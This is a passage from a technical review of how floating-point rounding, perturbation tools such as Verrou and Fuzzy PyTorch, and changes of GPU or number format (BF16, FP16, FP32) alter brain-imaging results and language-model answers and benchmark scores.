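The flat region also suggests that a user can set t to the precision of the number format and skip calibration. Otherwise the method would save little work, since calibration requires runs on several real platforms, and those runs already show how much the results vary. Later brain-imaging studies set t this way without calibrating.

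### New processors and new software versions

Processors, like operating-system updates, can change results. In *The Impact of Hardware Variability on Applications Packaged with Docker and Guix*, Vila, Medernach and colleagues (2024) ran FLIRT, a widely used program for aligning brain scans, on nine processor models and compared the differences between processors with those from random rounding. On average, changing the processor moved the aligned image by 0.1 mm and rotated it by 0.02 degrees, with maximums of 0.5 mm and 0.2 degrees. Random rounding caused changes of similar size, but they were uncorrelated with the hardware changes. The perturbed runs therefore gave a fair idea of the typical effect of new hardware but did not predict its effect on a particular scan.

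The real changes also followed a simpler pattern than random errors would. According to Camarasu-Pop's slides on the study, the researchers ran five builds of the program on nine computer clusters, each with a different processor model, and processed 148 scans with each of the 45 combinations. This produced only four distinct sets of results. The processors fell into two groups, depending on whether they supported AVX2, a set of instructions for doing several calculations at once, and switching processors within a group did not change the results.

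Perturbed runs can also help show whether a new software version has changed more than the rounding. In *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests*, Chatelain, Tetrel and colleagues (2023) developed such a test for fMRIPrep, which prepares brain scans for analysis. They ran version 20.2.1 with perturbations 30 times on scans from each of eight people and calculated the mean and standard deviation of every voxel. Their wrapper randomly added or subtracted one unit in the last place of each library result, which roughly corresponds to t = 53 in double precision and t = 24 in single precision. The test then compares one ordinary run of another version with these distributions and rejects that version if any voxel lies too far out in its distribution.

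For all eight people, the test accepted versions 20.2.0 to 20.2.4 and rejected 20.2.5 and later ones. The developers traced the change to a different interpolation method that version 20.2.5 used when converting some images to another format. The test also rejected every image that came from a different person. An evaluator would want a similar test when a score changes after a software update, since it separates a change in method from a change in rounding.

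To get these results, however, the researchers had to blur the images heavily. For most subjects, the test needed a smoothing width of 15 mm, while brain-imaging studies usually stay below 8 mm. With too little smoothing, the test rejected even the unperturbed result from the same software version that produced the perturbed runs. Chatelain and colleagues do not know why so much smoothing was necessary, and they point out that it makes the test less sensitive.

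Part of the reason may be that the test treats a standard deviation estimated from 30 runs as exact. The test checks about a million voxels, so at the usual 5% level it rejects an image only if a voxel lies more than about 5.5 standard deviations from the mean. If the voxels were independent and normally distributed, ignoring the error in that estimate would by itself cause roughly ten false alarms per image.

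### Does it matter which operations are perturbed?

Fuzzy libmath can reproduce platform changes only if the mathematical library causes enough of the differences between platforms, which may depend on the age of the software. *Neurodesk*, an article about a portable system for brain-imaging analysis, describes a repeat of the call-tracing experiment with newer software, in which the floating-point differences in mathematical functions were less severe than those Glatard and colleagues had found. Programs also call other libraries, such as those for matrix operations, which fuzzy libmath does not perturb.

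Mirhakimi, Chatelain and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Uncertainty in Linear Registration*, checked the library-only approach directly for one program. Registration is the alignment of a scan with a template. *File-based localization of numerical perturbations in data analysis pipelines* had already identified it as a frequent source of differences between operating systems. Mirhakimi and colleagues aligned the scans of 100 people with three software packages, SPM, FSL and ANTs, doing ten perturbed runs for each. For every person whose ordinary alignment passed a visual check, they computed how much the position of the aligned brain varied across the perturbed runs. The median standard deviations were:

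| Package | Median standard deviation |
| --- | --- |
| SPM | 0.0000000017 mm |
| FSL | 0.05 mm |
| ANTs | 0.07 mm |

Some cases were much worse than the median. In several cases with FSL and ANTs, the standard deviation exceeded 1 mm, which is more than the width of a voxel in the template. With ANTs, the alignments for four people passed the visual check in ordinary runs but failed it in perturbed runs.

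SPM's results could have varied so little because the program was stable or because the perturbations never reached it. To check, the researchers repeated the SPM runs with Verrou, which perturbs every floating-point operation, and found a similar range of variation. They attribute the stability to SPM's method of penalising implausible head shapes and sizes, which keeps small errors from producing a very different alignment. The check supports perturbing only the libraries for SPM, but the researchers did not repeat it for FSL or ANTs, where perturbations had much larger effects.

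An earlier experiment shows that the choice of which operations to perturb can matter a great deal. In *Comparing Perturbation Models for Evaluating Stability of Neuroimaging Pipelines*, Kiar, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues (2019) studied a program that maps the connections between 83 brain regions. Using scans of ten people, they did 100 perturbed runs per person for each perturbation method. They also ran the program on Ubuntu and Alpine Linux. Switching between these operating systems changed the maps very little, and in some cases not at all.

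The perturbed runs often changed the maps much more, even though the errors affected only the last bit of double precision. When Kiar and colleagues perturbed the Python code but not the underlying linear-algebra libraries, each person's map took one of a few distinct forms, some of which differed from the original as much as another person's map did. When they perturbed the libraries as well, the results varied continuously and were often closer to the original, but for two of the ten people the largest changes were still as large as the differences between people. Perturbing both took nearly seven times as long as an ordinary run.

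Perturbing more operations led to smaller changes. Kiar and colleagues suspect that a few errors at critical branches in the Python code pushed the program into different outcomes, while many small errors throughout the calculation partly cancelled out, but they did not test this explanation.

Salari and colleagues perturbed the functions they expected an update to alter, and got about the right spread. Kiar and colleagues perturbed far more of the program's arithmetic than a change of Linux system was likely to affect, and usually overestimated the change. Smaller errors might not have helped, because even the smallest error can change which path a program takes at a critical branch.

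### Noise within a person and differences between people

Whether the noise matters depends on the size of the difference a researcher wants to measure. Salari and colleagues therefore compared the distance between images from different runs on the same person's scans with the distance between images from different people. The average distance within a person was about 13 times smaller. When they grouped the images by similarity, each person's images mostly stayed together, and the order of similarity between people was the same for the real systems and the perturbed runs.

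Since distances here are root-mean-square differences, a ratio of 13 means that numerical noise accounts for roughly 1/13², or 0.6%, of the squared difference between two people. Noise this small is easily low enough to tell people apart, but many studies look for much smaller differences, such as the average effect of a disease. Chatelain (2026), in *New preprint (bioRxiv 2026)*, announces a measure for such studies, the Numerical-Population Variability Ratio. It compares numerical variation with variation between people to assess how much rounding could affect reported differences between patients with Parkinson's disease and others.

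The same comparison works for two language models. The spread of one model's score over its perturbed runs corresponds to the variation within a person, and the gap between the two models' scores to the difference between people. If the gap is no larger than the typical difference between two runs of the same model, rounding alone could explain it. A reassuring ratio for one pair of models is little evidence about another pair, because the gap may be twenty points between an old model and a new one but only one point between two close competitors.

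Each model also needs its own perturbed runs. In the fMRIPrep study, the average number of significant bits often differed by a factor of three between people, even though the program and the size of the errors were the same. Such differences can average out across large groups, and Mirhakimi and colleagues found no significant difference in stability between 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy people. A comparison of two models has no group to average over, so one model may be much more sensitive to rounding than the other.

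The brain-imaging evidence is weakest on whether perturbation reproduces platform shifts that move many results in the same direction. This question matters most for a benchmark score, because averaging over many items largely cancels independent errors but not a shared shift. Glatard and colleagues found a shared shift in measurements of the thickness of the brain's outer layer. In some regions, the average difference between the two clusters across the 150 people was not zero. Salari and colleagues compared the spread of individual voxels and the distances between whole images, but did not test whether perturbed runs reproduce a shared shift.

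An evaluator could test this on a language model by following the same steps, replacing the voxels with test items and the three Linux systems with several GPUs or library versions. The wrapper itself would be of little use, because most of a language model's arithmetic runs in GPU kernels that never call the GNU mathematical library.

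## Can a language model be run under Monte-Carlo arithmetic?

Researchers have run a small language model under Monte-Carlo arithmetic on a CPU. But evaluations normally run on GPUs, where Verificarlo and Verrou help no more than fuzzy libmath does. Verificarlo needs source code, and NVIDIA distributes its matrix library only in compiled form. Verrou works on compiled programs but perturbs only the instructions that the CPU executes. Neither tool can therefore perturb the long sums inside GPU kernels, where most differences between platforms arise.

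*An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026) cites three tools for floating-point errors in GPU programs: FpChecker, BinFPE and GPU-FPX. These detect exceptions, such as division by zero, but do not measure how much rounding can change a result.

Closed kernels can sometimes be reverse-engineered. Yang and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's matrix library adds up its products by profiling it and running numerical experiments, and they reproduced its output byte for byte on three generations of GPU. Somebody could use such a reconstruction to write an open kernel that adds in the same order, and then perturb its sums. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

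### Perturbing every operation on a CPU

Closed-source libraries limited the choice of tools even in earlier studies on CPUs. In *Numerical Stability of DeepGOPlus Inference*, Gonzalez Pepe, Chatelain and colleagues (2022) tested a neural network that predicts a protein's function from its sequence. They could not compile the network's framework, TensorFlow, with Verificarlo, and they could not recompile Intel's matrix library because it is closed-source. Instead, they used Verrou to run the network ten times with random rounding. They avoided precision bounding because it makes programs fail more often. The network was very stable. *Numerical Uncertainty of Convolutional Neural Networks Inference for Structural Brain MRI Analysis* (2023) describes the same approach for two brain-imaging networks, with scans of 35 people.

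Verrou is too slow for much larger models. It can make a network with only a few million parameters run 10 to 1,000 times slower, according to Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Fuzzy PyTorch*. Their faster alternative is a version of PyTorch that they compiled with Verificarlo, so that each basic arithmetic operation calls a new library named PRISM. Verificarlo's older method computes each result at a higher precision and adds the noise there. PRISM instead recovers the exact rounding error of an ordinary operation with a few more ordinary operations, and it handles many numbers at once. It offers two modes:

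- Stochastic rounding leaves exact results alone, so 1 + 1 is always 2.
- Up-down rounding rounds the result normally and then moves it to the next number up or down, with equal probability. It changes even exact results, so 1 + 1 comes out slightly above or below 2.

The two modes also give different averages. When Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues summed 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... in FP32, the mean under stochastic rounding was close to the double-precision total. The mean under up-down rounding approached the ordinary FP32 total, with a wider spread. In that test, up-down rounding showed how the ordinary program's result might vary, while stochastic rounding also removed some of that result's error.

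Fuzzy PyTorch does not perturb exponentials, logarithms or argmax, which finds the position of the largest value. When the researchers perturbed the internal steps of exponentials and logarithms, the results were very inaccurate, especially for inputs near zero, which is the kind of failure Kahan warned about. Under up-down rounding, argmax could pick the wrong one of two close values. Leaving argmax unperturbed suits an evaluator, because choosing the largest logit is a comparison and involves no rounding. But every softmax uses exponentials, so leaving them unperturbed is a real gap.

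The researchers tested the tool on models with 1 million to 341 million parameters, and it ran 5 to 60 times as fast as Verrou on a single processor thread. The speedup was largest for a convolutional network for brain scans. For WavLM, a speech model that uses the transformer architecture, as language models do, the tool was only about 6 times as fast with up-down rounding and 8 times as fast with stochastic rounding.

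### Stable accuracy, less stable probabilities

The most relevant result for evaluations also comes from WavLM, which Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues used to detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. Its accuracy kept 6.17 significant digits on average across the perturbed runs. Repeated ordinary runs also gave 6.17, so this is effectively the highest value the estimate can reach, and the perturbations had no visible effect on accuracy. However, the class probabilities kept only about 4 digits.

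Choosing the class with the largest value hides the variation. With two classes, an error in the fourth digit changes the diagnosis only if the probability is within about 0.0001 of 0.5, and few recordings are likely to be that close.

A language model makes such a choice at every token. If each choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, independently of the others, at least one token would change in 63% of 10,000-token answers. A classifier's stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a language model's long answers will be stable. Evaluators who perturb a language model should record the token margins as well as the grades, because the margins show how close the model came to a different answer.

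### A small GPT-2 under random rounding

The closest published work to a perturbed evaluation is *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro, October 2026), which used Fuzzy PyTorch to run DistilGPT-2, a six-layer language model, on 1,020 tokens of text. It measured perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token (lower is better), to find out whether stochastic or ordinary rounding works better at low precision. The model did not write any answers, so there were no grades that could change. Nobody appears to have published perturbed runs for a language model's benchmark or safety score.

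At t = 24, the precision of FP32, the perturbations changed the average loss by less than a ten-millionth over eight runs. At t = 8, the precision of BF16, perplexity rose from 62.5 to 97.7 with ordinary rounding and to an average of 139.3 with stochastic rounding (standard deviation 3.6 across five runs).

A real BF16 model should degrade much less than this. GPU kernels usually multiply BF16 numbers, add the products in FP32, and round only the total to BF16, whereas the emulation at t = 8 rounded every intermediate sum to 8 bits. Perturbing every operation at BF16 precision therefore simulates a much less accurate computation than the one that produced the score. A more faithful simulation would keep t = 24 for the arithmetic inside each layer and round only the layer's output to BF16.

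### Where the error enters on a GPU

This division of labour between FP32 and BF16 makes it possible to perturb a model without opening its kernels. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, examined the machine instructions of the main kernels on an NVIDIA A100. In the matrix kernels, at least 93% of the floating-point instructions took BF16 inputs and added in FP32. They then split each kernel's error into two parts:

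total error = (rounded output − unrounded output) + (unrounded output − exact output).

The first part comes from rounding the result to 16 bits when it leaves the kernel, and the second from the arithmetic inside the kernel. The first part was much larger in almost every important kernel. Attention had a relatively larger internal error because the software's default there was TF32, which has only 10 fraction bits.

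Zhu and colleagues also tested this directly by running a model entirely in FP32 but cutting off digits from every kernel's output. As they kept more bits, fewer answers to a set of medical questions changed, and the answers became almost perfectly stable well before they reached the full 23 fraction bits of FP32. They conclude that differences between GPUs are "strictly a kernel boundary problem".

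Rounding to BF16 always gives the same result for the same input, so it cannot by itself make two platforms disagree. The disagreement has to start in the FP32 sums, and the rounding then magnifies it. Suppose one GPU computes 1.00390613 and another computes 1.00390637, which are two steps apart in FP32. The midpoint between the BF16 numbers 1 and 1.0078125 is 1.00390625, so the first GPU stores 1 and the second stores 1.0078125, which makes the difference about 33,000 times larger.

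Zhu and colleagues measured how far BF16 runs were from an FP32 run, not how far runs on two BF16 platforms were from each other. The two distances can differ because platforms that round most values the same way share much of their error, and this difference affects how large the perturbation should be.

### Rounding each layer's output

The following pseudocode perturbs a BF16 model on a GPU. A layer here means any operation whose result the model stores in BF16.

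```
for run = 1 to 30:
    seed the noise generator with the run number
    for each question (greedy decoding, fixed batches):
        until the answer is complete:
            for each layer:
                y = the layer's output, kept in FP32
                for each non-zero number v in y:
                    e = floor(log2(|v|)) + 1
                    r = random number from -1/2 to 1/2
                    replace v with v + r * 2^(e - t)
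                round y to BF16 and pass it on
            add the token with the largest logit
        grade the answer
    save the score, the grades and the token margins
```

The kernel must return its output in FP32. If the kernel has already rounded the output to BF16, noise at t = 8 moves a number by at most half a step, and the final rounding almost always returns that number to its previous value. Up-down rounding avoids this problem because it moves a number by a full step.

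The virtual precision t determines how many stored values change. If the FP32 results fall evenly between neighbouring BF16 numbers, the share that ends up on a different number than in the ordinary run is 2^(6 − t):

- At t = 8 it is one in 4. This imitates the whole rounding error of BF16.
- At t = 20 it is about one in 16,000.
- At t = 24 it is about one in 262,000. This imitates a single rounding error in FP32.

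Two real platforms differ at first only in their FP32 sums, where errors build up over thousands of additions, which suggests a t somewhat below 24. Setting t to 8 could overstate the difference between them. But a few changed values in an early layer affect nearly every value in later layers, so the final spread may depend little on the size of the initial differences. The brain-imaging pipeline gave about the same spread for every t from 21 to 53. Nobody has checked whether language models behave the same way, but running this code at several values of t would be an easy test.

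This method covers all the layers and carries errors forward from one layer and token to the next, but it misses the pattern of errors specific to a given kernel. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro found that in one long sum in each layer of DistilGPT-2, ordinary rounding errors partly add up in the same direction, probably because most of its inputs are positive. Random errors tend to cancel instead.

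### Tools and chips that could do it

*Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (Chen, 2026) tests noisefloat, the published tool most like this pseudocode, on an A100 GPU. Noisefloat carries three copies of each value through a PyTorch model and rounds them as CESTAC does. It cannot apply this rounding to the additions inside a matrix multiplication. When the three copies of an input are almost identical, it perturbs the input before multiplying, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

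Chen deliberately put unstable operations into small classifiers for images and news headlines, and noisefloat ranked them among the operations with the fewest significant digits. Some of these operations had little effect on the predicted class, because later layers absorbed the error when the top class scored far enough above the others.

An evaluation with written answers would need a different design. The three copies in noisefloat go through the model together, but once two of them produce different tokens, their contexts differ and they have to become separate runs.

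QPyTorch, an older simulator of low-precision formats, also offers stochastic rounding. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro point out that it computes the sums inside matrix multiplications in ordinary FP32. This was a drawback for their study, but BF16 kernels also compute these sums in FP32, so QPyTorch might suit an evaluator well.

A tool that perturbs every operation on a GPU is still some way off. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues suggest two ways to build one. NVBit, which modifies compiled GPU programs as they run, could reach code inside closed-source libraries but works only on NVIDIA hardware. IREE, a compiler, could support more types of hardware but would take a lot of work to connect to PyTorch. By October 2026, Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro had reported an early GPU prototype of PRISM.

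Some chips can already round stochastically, mainly for the benefit of training:

- Graphcore's processors combine random-number generation with some of their floating-point arithmetic.
- Amazon's NeuronCore-v2 has a stochastic mode for converting FP32 to BF16.
- NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have conversion instructions that take random bits from the program.

The conversion features are promising because they act where Zhu and colleagues found most of the error. A kernel that used them for its output would perform the random rounding at t = 8 with very little delay. But existing closed kernels do not use them, so somebody would have to write new ones. Users also cannot choose t on this hardware.

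The number of random bits a chip uses also affects how accurately it performs stochastic rounding. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of rounding π to four digits. Exact stochastic rounding gives 3.142 about 59% of the time and 3.141 otherwise. A device with two random bits can produce probabilities only in steps of 25%, so it would give 3.142 half the time. Evaluators should check the number of random bits before relying on a chip's rounding mode, because an error in the probabilities can add up over thousands of operations.

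### Adding noise to the logits

Perturbing only the logits takes much less computation. The evaluator runs the model once, saves the margin m between the top two logits at each token, and assumes that rounding errors in the margin follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The probability that the two logits swap order is then Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For m = 0.125 and s = 0.0625, the probability is 2.3%. If the evaluator reads multiple-choice answers directly from the logits, the same run gives a flip probability for every question.

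The difficulty is choosing s. The noise in a single logit is a poor guide, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If rounding shifts logit j by Δⱼ, the distance between the old and new distributions (measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence) is approximately

½ Σⱼ pⱼ(Δⱼ − Δ̄)², where Δ̄ = Σⱼ pⱼΔⱼ.

Rounding errors matter only when they shift some logits more than others. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro lowered the precision of one part of DistilGPT-2 at a time to t = 6. Random rounding in a matrix multiplication inside each layer moved the logits by 6.2 on average (root mean square), compared with 4.3 for rounding in the final step that produces them. Yet by their second-order estimate, the rounding inside the layers added only 0.08 to the loss, compared with 4.6 from the final step, because errors from inside the model mostly moved all the logits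 together. An evaluator who measured the noise in single logits and then applied it to each one independently would greatly overestimate the number of changed tokens.

Independent logit noise also omits errors that carry over from one token to later ones. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache and reuses them for each new token, so one error can affect many later tokens. Zhu and colleagues list this cache as one of three sources of error in a layer, together with errors from earlier layers and new rounding. The method is also incomplete for written answers, because after a token changes, the model has to write the rest of the answer again before anyone can grade it.

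### Using real changes as draws

Evaluators can avoid simulation by rerunning the test with different batch sizes, numbers of GPUs or kernels, and treating each configuration as one draw. This method includes everything that happens inside closed kernels and doesn't require choosing t.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a retitled version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues use such runs to measure how much the probability of the same token varies. With both two and four GPUs, the probability varied about 5 to 11 times as much in BF16 as in FP16, depending on the model and the test. This roughly matches the factor of 8 expected from FP16's three extra fraction bits.

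Real changes are few in number and not independent of one another. Several batch sizes may use the same order of addition and give identical results, as happened in one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, so ten configurations may provide only three or four distinct draws. They also cover only the hardware and software that the evaluator has access to. Zhu and colleagues found that the size of the error was very similar on the A100, the H100 and AMD's MI300X when the number format stayed the same, but errors of the same size can still change different answers.

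### What thirty runs would cost

A test with 500 questions and 1,000-token answers generates 500,000 tokens per run. Zhu and colleagues measured 41.7 milliseconds per output token for Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters, in BF16 on an H100 GPU. If the GPU works on 32 answers at once, at that speed for each, an ordinary run takes 500,000 × 0.0417/32 = 652 seconds, or about 11 minutes.

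No published timing exists for rounding each layer's output on a model of this size. If the extra work doubles the time, thirty runs take about 11 hours.

If each token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, a run on the CPU requires 7 × 10¹⁵ of these pairs. A server that does a trillion pairs per second would finish an ordinary run in about 2 hours. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro measured a 19-fold slowdown for combined multiply-add operations in FP32 under PRISM, so one run would take 37 hours and thirty runs would take 46 days. Verificarlo's older method was 88 times slower than ordinary arithmetic, so thirty runs would take about 7 months.

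| Method | Covers | Misses | Time for 30 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every operation, on a CPU | All basic arithmetic | GPU kernels and their order of addition | 46 days on one server |
| Each layer's output, on a GPU | Rounding wherever the model stores a result | Error patterns of particular kernels | 11 hours on one H100 |
| Logits only | The final choice of each token | Errors that persist between tokens | 11 minutes, plus rewriting changed answers |
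| Real changes of batch size, GPU count or kernel | Actual arithmetic, including closed kernels | Platforms the evaluator does not have | 5 to 6 hours at H100 speed, if 30 distinct configurations exist |

These times don't include reading the questions. The CPU figure is also probably too low, because a matrix multiplication spends less of its time waiting for memory than the simple array loops that gave the 19-fold slowdown. In those loops, the processor can do some of the extra operations while it waits.

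Most evaluators have two practical options: switching between real configurations or rounding each layer's output. They could first count how many grades flip between the few real configurations they have, then choose the t at which perturbed runs flip about as many. The brain-imaging researchers calibrated their perturbations in much the same way. The perturbed runs would then provide the many independent draws that real hardware cannot.

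## How far do capability scores move when only the platform changes?

Moving a model to another platform typically changes its score by a point or two on a test with several hundred questions, and by much more on a test with thirty. The wording of the answers changes far more than the scores do. In 16-bit formats, a new platform often changes the wording of nearly every long answer.

### How a rounding difference changes an answer

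Two platforms choose different tokens when rounding shifts the token margin by more than the margin itself. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the margin at 2.6 million positions, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three types of NVIDIA GPU (A100, L40S and H100). The median margin was between 4 and 19 logits, depending on the model. In BF16, changing the GPU typically shifted the margin by only 0.063 logits, but about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1.

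For small x, the share of positions where the top token leads the runner-up by less than x logits is roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. Only a shift towards the runner-up can change the token, which halves the risk. With ρ at 0.1 and a typical shift of 0.063 logits, the probability q that a given token changes is about ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or 0.003. When the GPUs did the arithmetic in FP32, the typical shift was 0.00002 to 0.00004 logits, which makes q one or two in a million.

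If every token has the same independent chance of changing, the share of answers of L tokens that diverge is

1 − (1 − q)^L.

When q = 0.0001, 63% of 10,000-token answers diverge, as calculated earlier, but only 10% of 1,000-token answers and 1% of 100-token answers do. With the BF16 value of q = 0.003, about 59% of 300-token answers and practically all 10,000-token answers diverge.

Cooper and colleagues put their measured margins and shifts into the formula and compared its predictions with the divergence they observed in 18 combinations of model, test and arithmetic. The median prediction was 1.5 times the observed rate. That is a good match for such a simple model, since the observed rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%. The formula may overpredict divergence because near-ties cluster in certain answers. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of answers differed between at least two of the three GPUs.

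*Vega-Fafnir* (2026) also supports this mechanism, with experiments on speculative decoding, in which the main model checks several proposed tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. This changes the shapes of the matrices and therefore the rounding. The largest margin at any of 296 divergences was 0.375 logits, while the median margin over all positions was 3.12. A token's position in the answer did not help predict a divergence, which fits the assumption that q stays constant.

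*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same GPU. The error accumulated in the model's layers was about the same whether or not the token changed, so a change depended on the margin between the top two logits. In 30 of 59 divergent answers from a 1.1-billion-parameter model, those logits were exactly tied at the step where the token changed. Ties are common in BF16 because the numbers it can represent are so far apart. Cooper and colleagues found a median margin of 0.125 logits at the changed tokens, as did Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. The margin was the same in the earlier example of "know" and "have".

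Cooper and colleagues also repeated each evaluation on the same GPU with different seeds, which affected greedy decoding only by changing how requests were batched. At most 25% of these pairs of answers differed. The rate across GPUs was higher partly because an answer counted as divergent there if any two of the three GPUs disagreed. Still, the difference fits Cankaya's ranking, in which the GPU model matters more than the batch size.

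Platforms can also diverge for reasons unrelated to rounding. One of the three models, Llama 3.2, has a prompt template that inserts today's date. When an evaluation ran past midnight, the prompts no longer matched, and up to 37.6% of answers that would otherwise have been identical differed between GPUs. Cooper and colleagues had to use the same date in every prompt to measure the effect of the hardware.

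### A different answer often gets the same grade

*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two NVIDIA GPUs of the same architecture, with identical requests and a batch-invariant server. The tokens differed in about 58% of the calls, but no configuration's accuracy differed by more than one percentage point.

The share of grades that flip depends on the task. Du and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Only 26% of its answers were identical in BF16 and FP16, but just 2.4% got a different result when the researchers ran the programs. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, 19% of the model's grades flipped. That figure may be unusually high, because the researchers left out the chat formatting the model normally receives.

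*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports how often grades changed between repeated runs under varying server load. When the model only had to sort short texts into categories, at most 1.5% of grades differed between any two runs. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning, up to 9.8% differed. The accuracy of one unchanged prompt on GSM8K ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%.

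Scores move less than individual grades because flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a share f of the grades on a test of N questions flips, and each flip is equally likely to raise or lower the score. The change in the score then has a standard deviation of √(f/N). If 10% of grades flip, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point on 1,000 questions and 5.8 points on 30. The formula fails if a platform shift makes most of the flips go the same way.

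### Four models on twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how the platform affects scores. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Two were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the answer and could use up to 32,768 tokens. The other two could use up to 2,048. Each model took five tests in mathematics and programming on twelve configurations:

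- two types of GPU, the L40S and the A100
- two or four GPUs
- batches of 8, 16 or 32

The runs used greedy decoding in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points, for two of the tests. AIME'24 has 30 questions from a mathematics competition for American school pupils, and MATH500 has 500 competition problems.

| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
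| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

On the three programming tests, the BF16 spread was between 0.4 and 2.3 points.

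Answers clearly vary less across platforms in FP32 than in the other formats. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, the main text of the paper reports that over 90% of answers diverged somewhere among the configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The appendix gives different figures, 99.6% and 5.8%, but the gap is large in both. The first difference also came earlier in BF16, at token 65 on average, compared with token 1,826 in FP32.

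FP16 is a less reliable improvement. It cuts rounding errors to an eighth of their BF16 size, but for the two reasoning models on AIME'24, the spread stayed at about 6 points and every answer still diverged. Smaller errors only delay the first changed token, so a long answer can still reach one. The other two models write shorter answers, and FP16 reduced their spread on both tests.

Reasoning models are sensitive partly because their answers are long. In a talk on the work, Yuan and colleagues add that these models often assign nearly equal probabilities to several possible next tokens. They suspect this results from training, which rewards a model for trying varied approaches.

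The spread of 9.15 points is the paper's most striking result, but each AIME'24 question is worth 3.3 points. On the six A100 configurations, the BF16 scores ranged from 11 to 16 correct answers out of 30, while FP32 always gave 13. A useful comparison is the spread that would result if the model answered every question afresh. If question i has a probability pᵢ of a correct answer, the standard deviation of the score is

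√(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N).

If the variance per question averages 0.1, drawing a new set of answers at random gives a standard deviation of 5.8 points on a 30-question test. The measured spread on the A100s was 5.4 points, so changing the batch size or the number of GPUs in BF16 had about the same effect on this test as redrawing the answers.

The formula also suggests that 9.15 overstates the typical spread. Even if every question were a coin toss, independent answers would give a standard deviation of only 9.1 points. With twelve configurations, the 95% confidence interval around 9.15 runs from about 6.5 to 15.5, so the true value may well be nearer 7.

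### Was one GPU better than the other?

The spread over twelve configurations combines numerical noise with any platform shift between the A100 and the L40S. Yuan and colleagues also give the standard deviation for each GPU type separately, which makes it possible to work out the gap between the two averages. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, the separate values are 5.44 points on the A100 and 11.81 on the L40S. The calculation goes as follows:

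- The total sum of squares is 11 × 9.15² = 921.
- The part within the two GPU types is 5 × (5.44² + 11.81²) = 845.
- The remaining 76 equals 3d², where d is the gap between the averages, so d is about 5 points.

The 5-point gap has a standard error of 5.3 points, so noise alone could easily produce it. On MATH500, the same calculation gives gaps of about half a point or less for all four models, each smaller than its standard error. The data therefore show plenty of numerical noise but no clear platform shift between these two GPUs. However, twelve configurations are too few to detect a shift of half a point.

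### Does rounding add to sampling noise?

Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding also makes averages over several sampled runs less reliable, and that evaluators who use BF16 may need substantially more runs. In the talk, they put the extra spread at 0.3 to 2 points. They warn that if hardware alone causes a standard deviation of 2 points, an improvement has to be at least 4 points to be convincing.

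To test this, they sampled at a temperature of 0.7 on the six A100 configurations and calculated the standard deviation of the six average scores. On AIME'24 they averaged 16 or 64 runs per configuration. Sampling noise alone would give a spread of √(0.1/(30 × 16)) = 1.4 points with 16 runs and 0.7 points with 64, if p(1 − p) again averages 0.1. The values for the two reasoning models are close to this:

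| Model | Runs | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Sampling noise alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 1.72 | 0.83 | 1.18 | about 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 | 1.51 | 1.88 | 0.86 | about 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.74 | about 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.50 | about 0.7 |

No variation is left that would need rounding to explain it. The formats also don't follow a consistent order in how much their scores vary. With only six configurations, one standard deviation must be more than 2.7 times another for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these comparisons between formats reaches that ratio. Yuan and colleagues accept that the small size of AIME'24 explains why FP32 varied more than BF16 in one case. The same caution applies to the cases where FP32 varied less.

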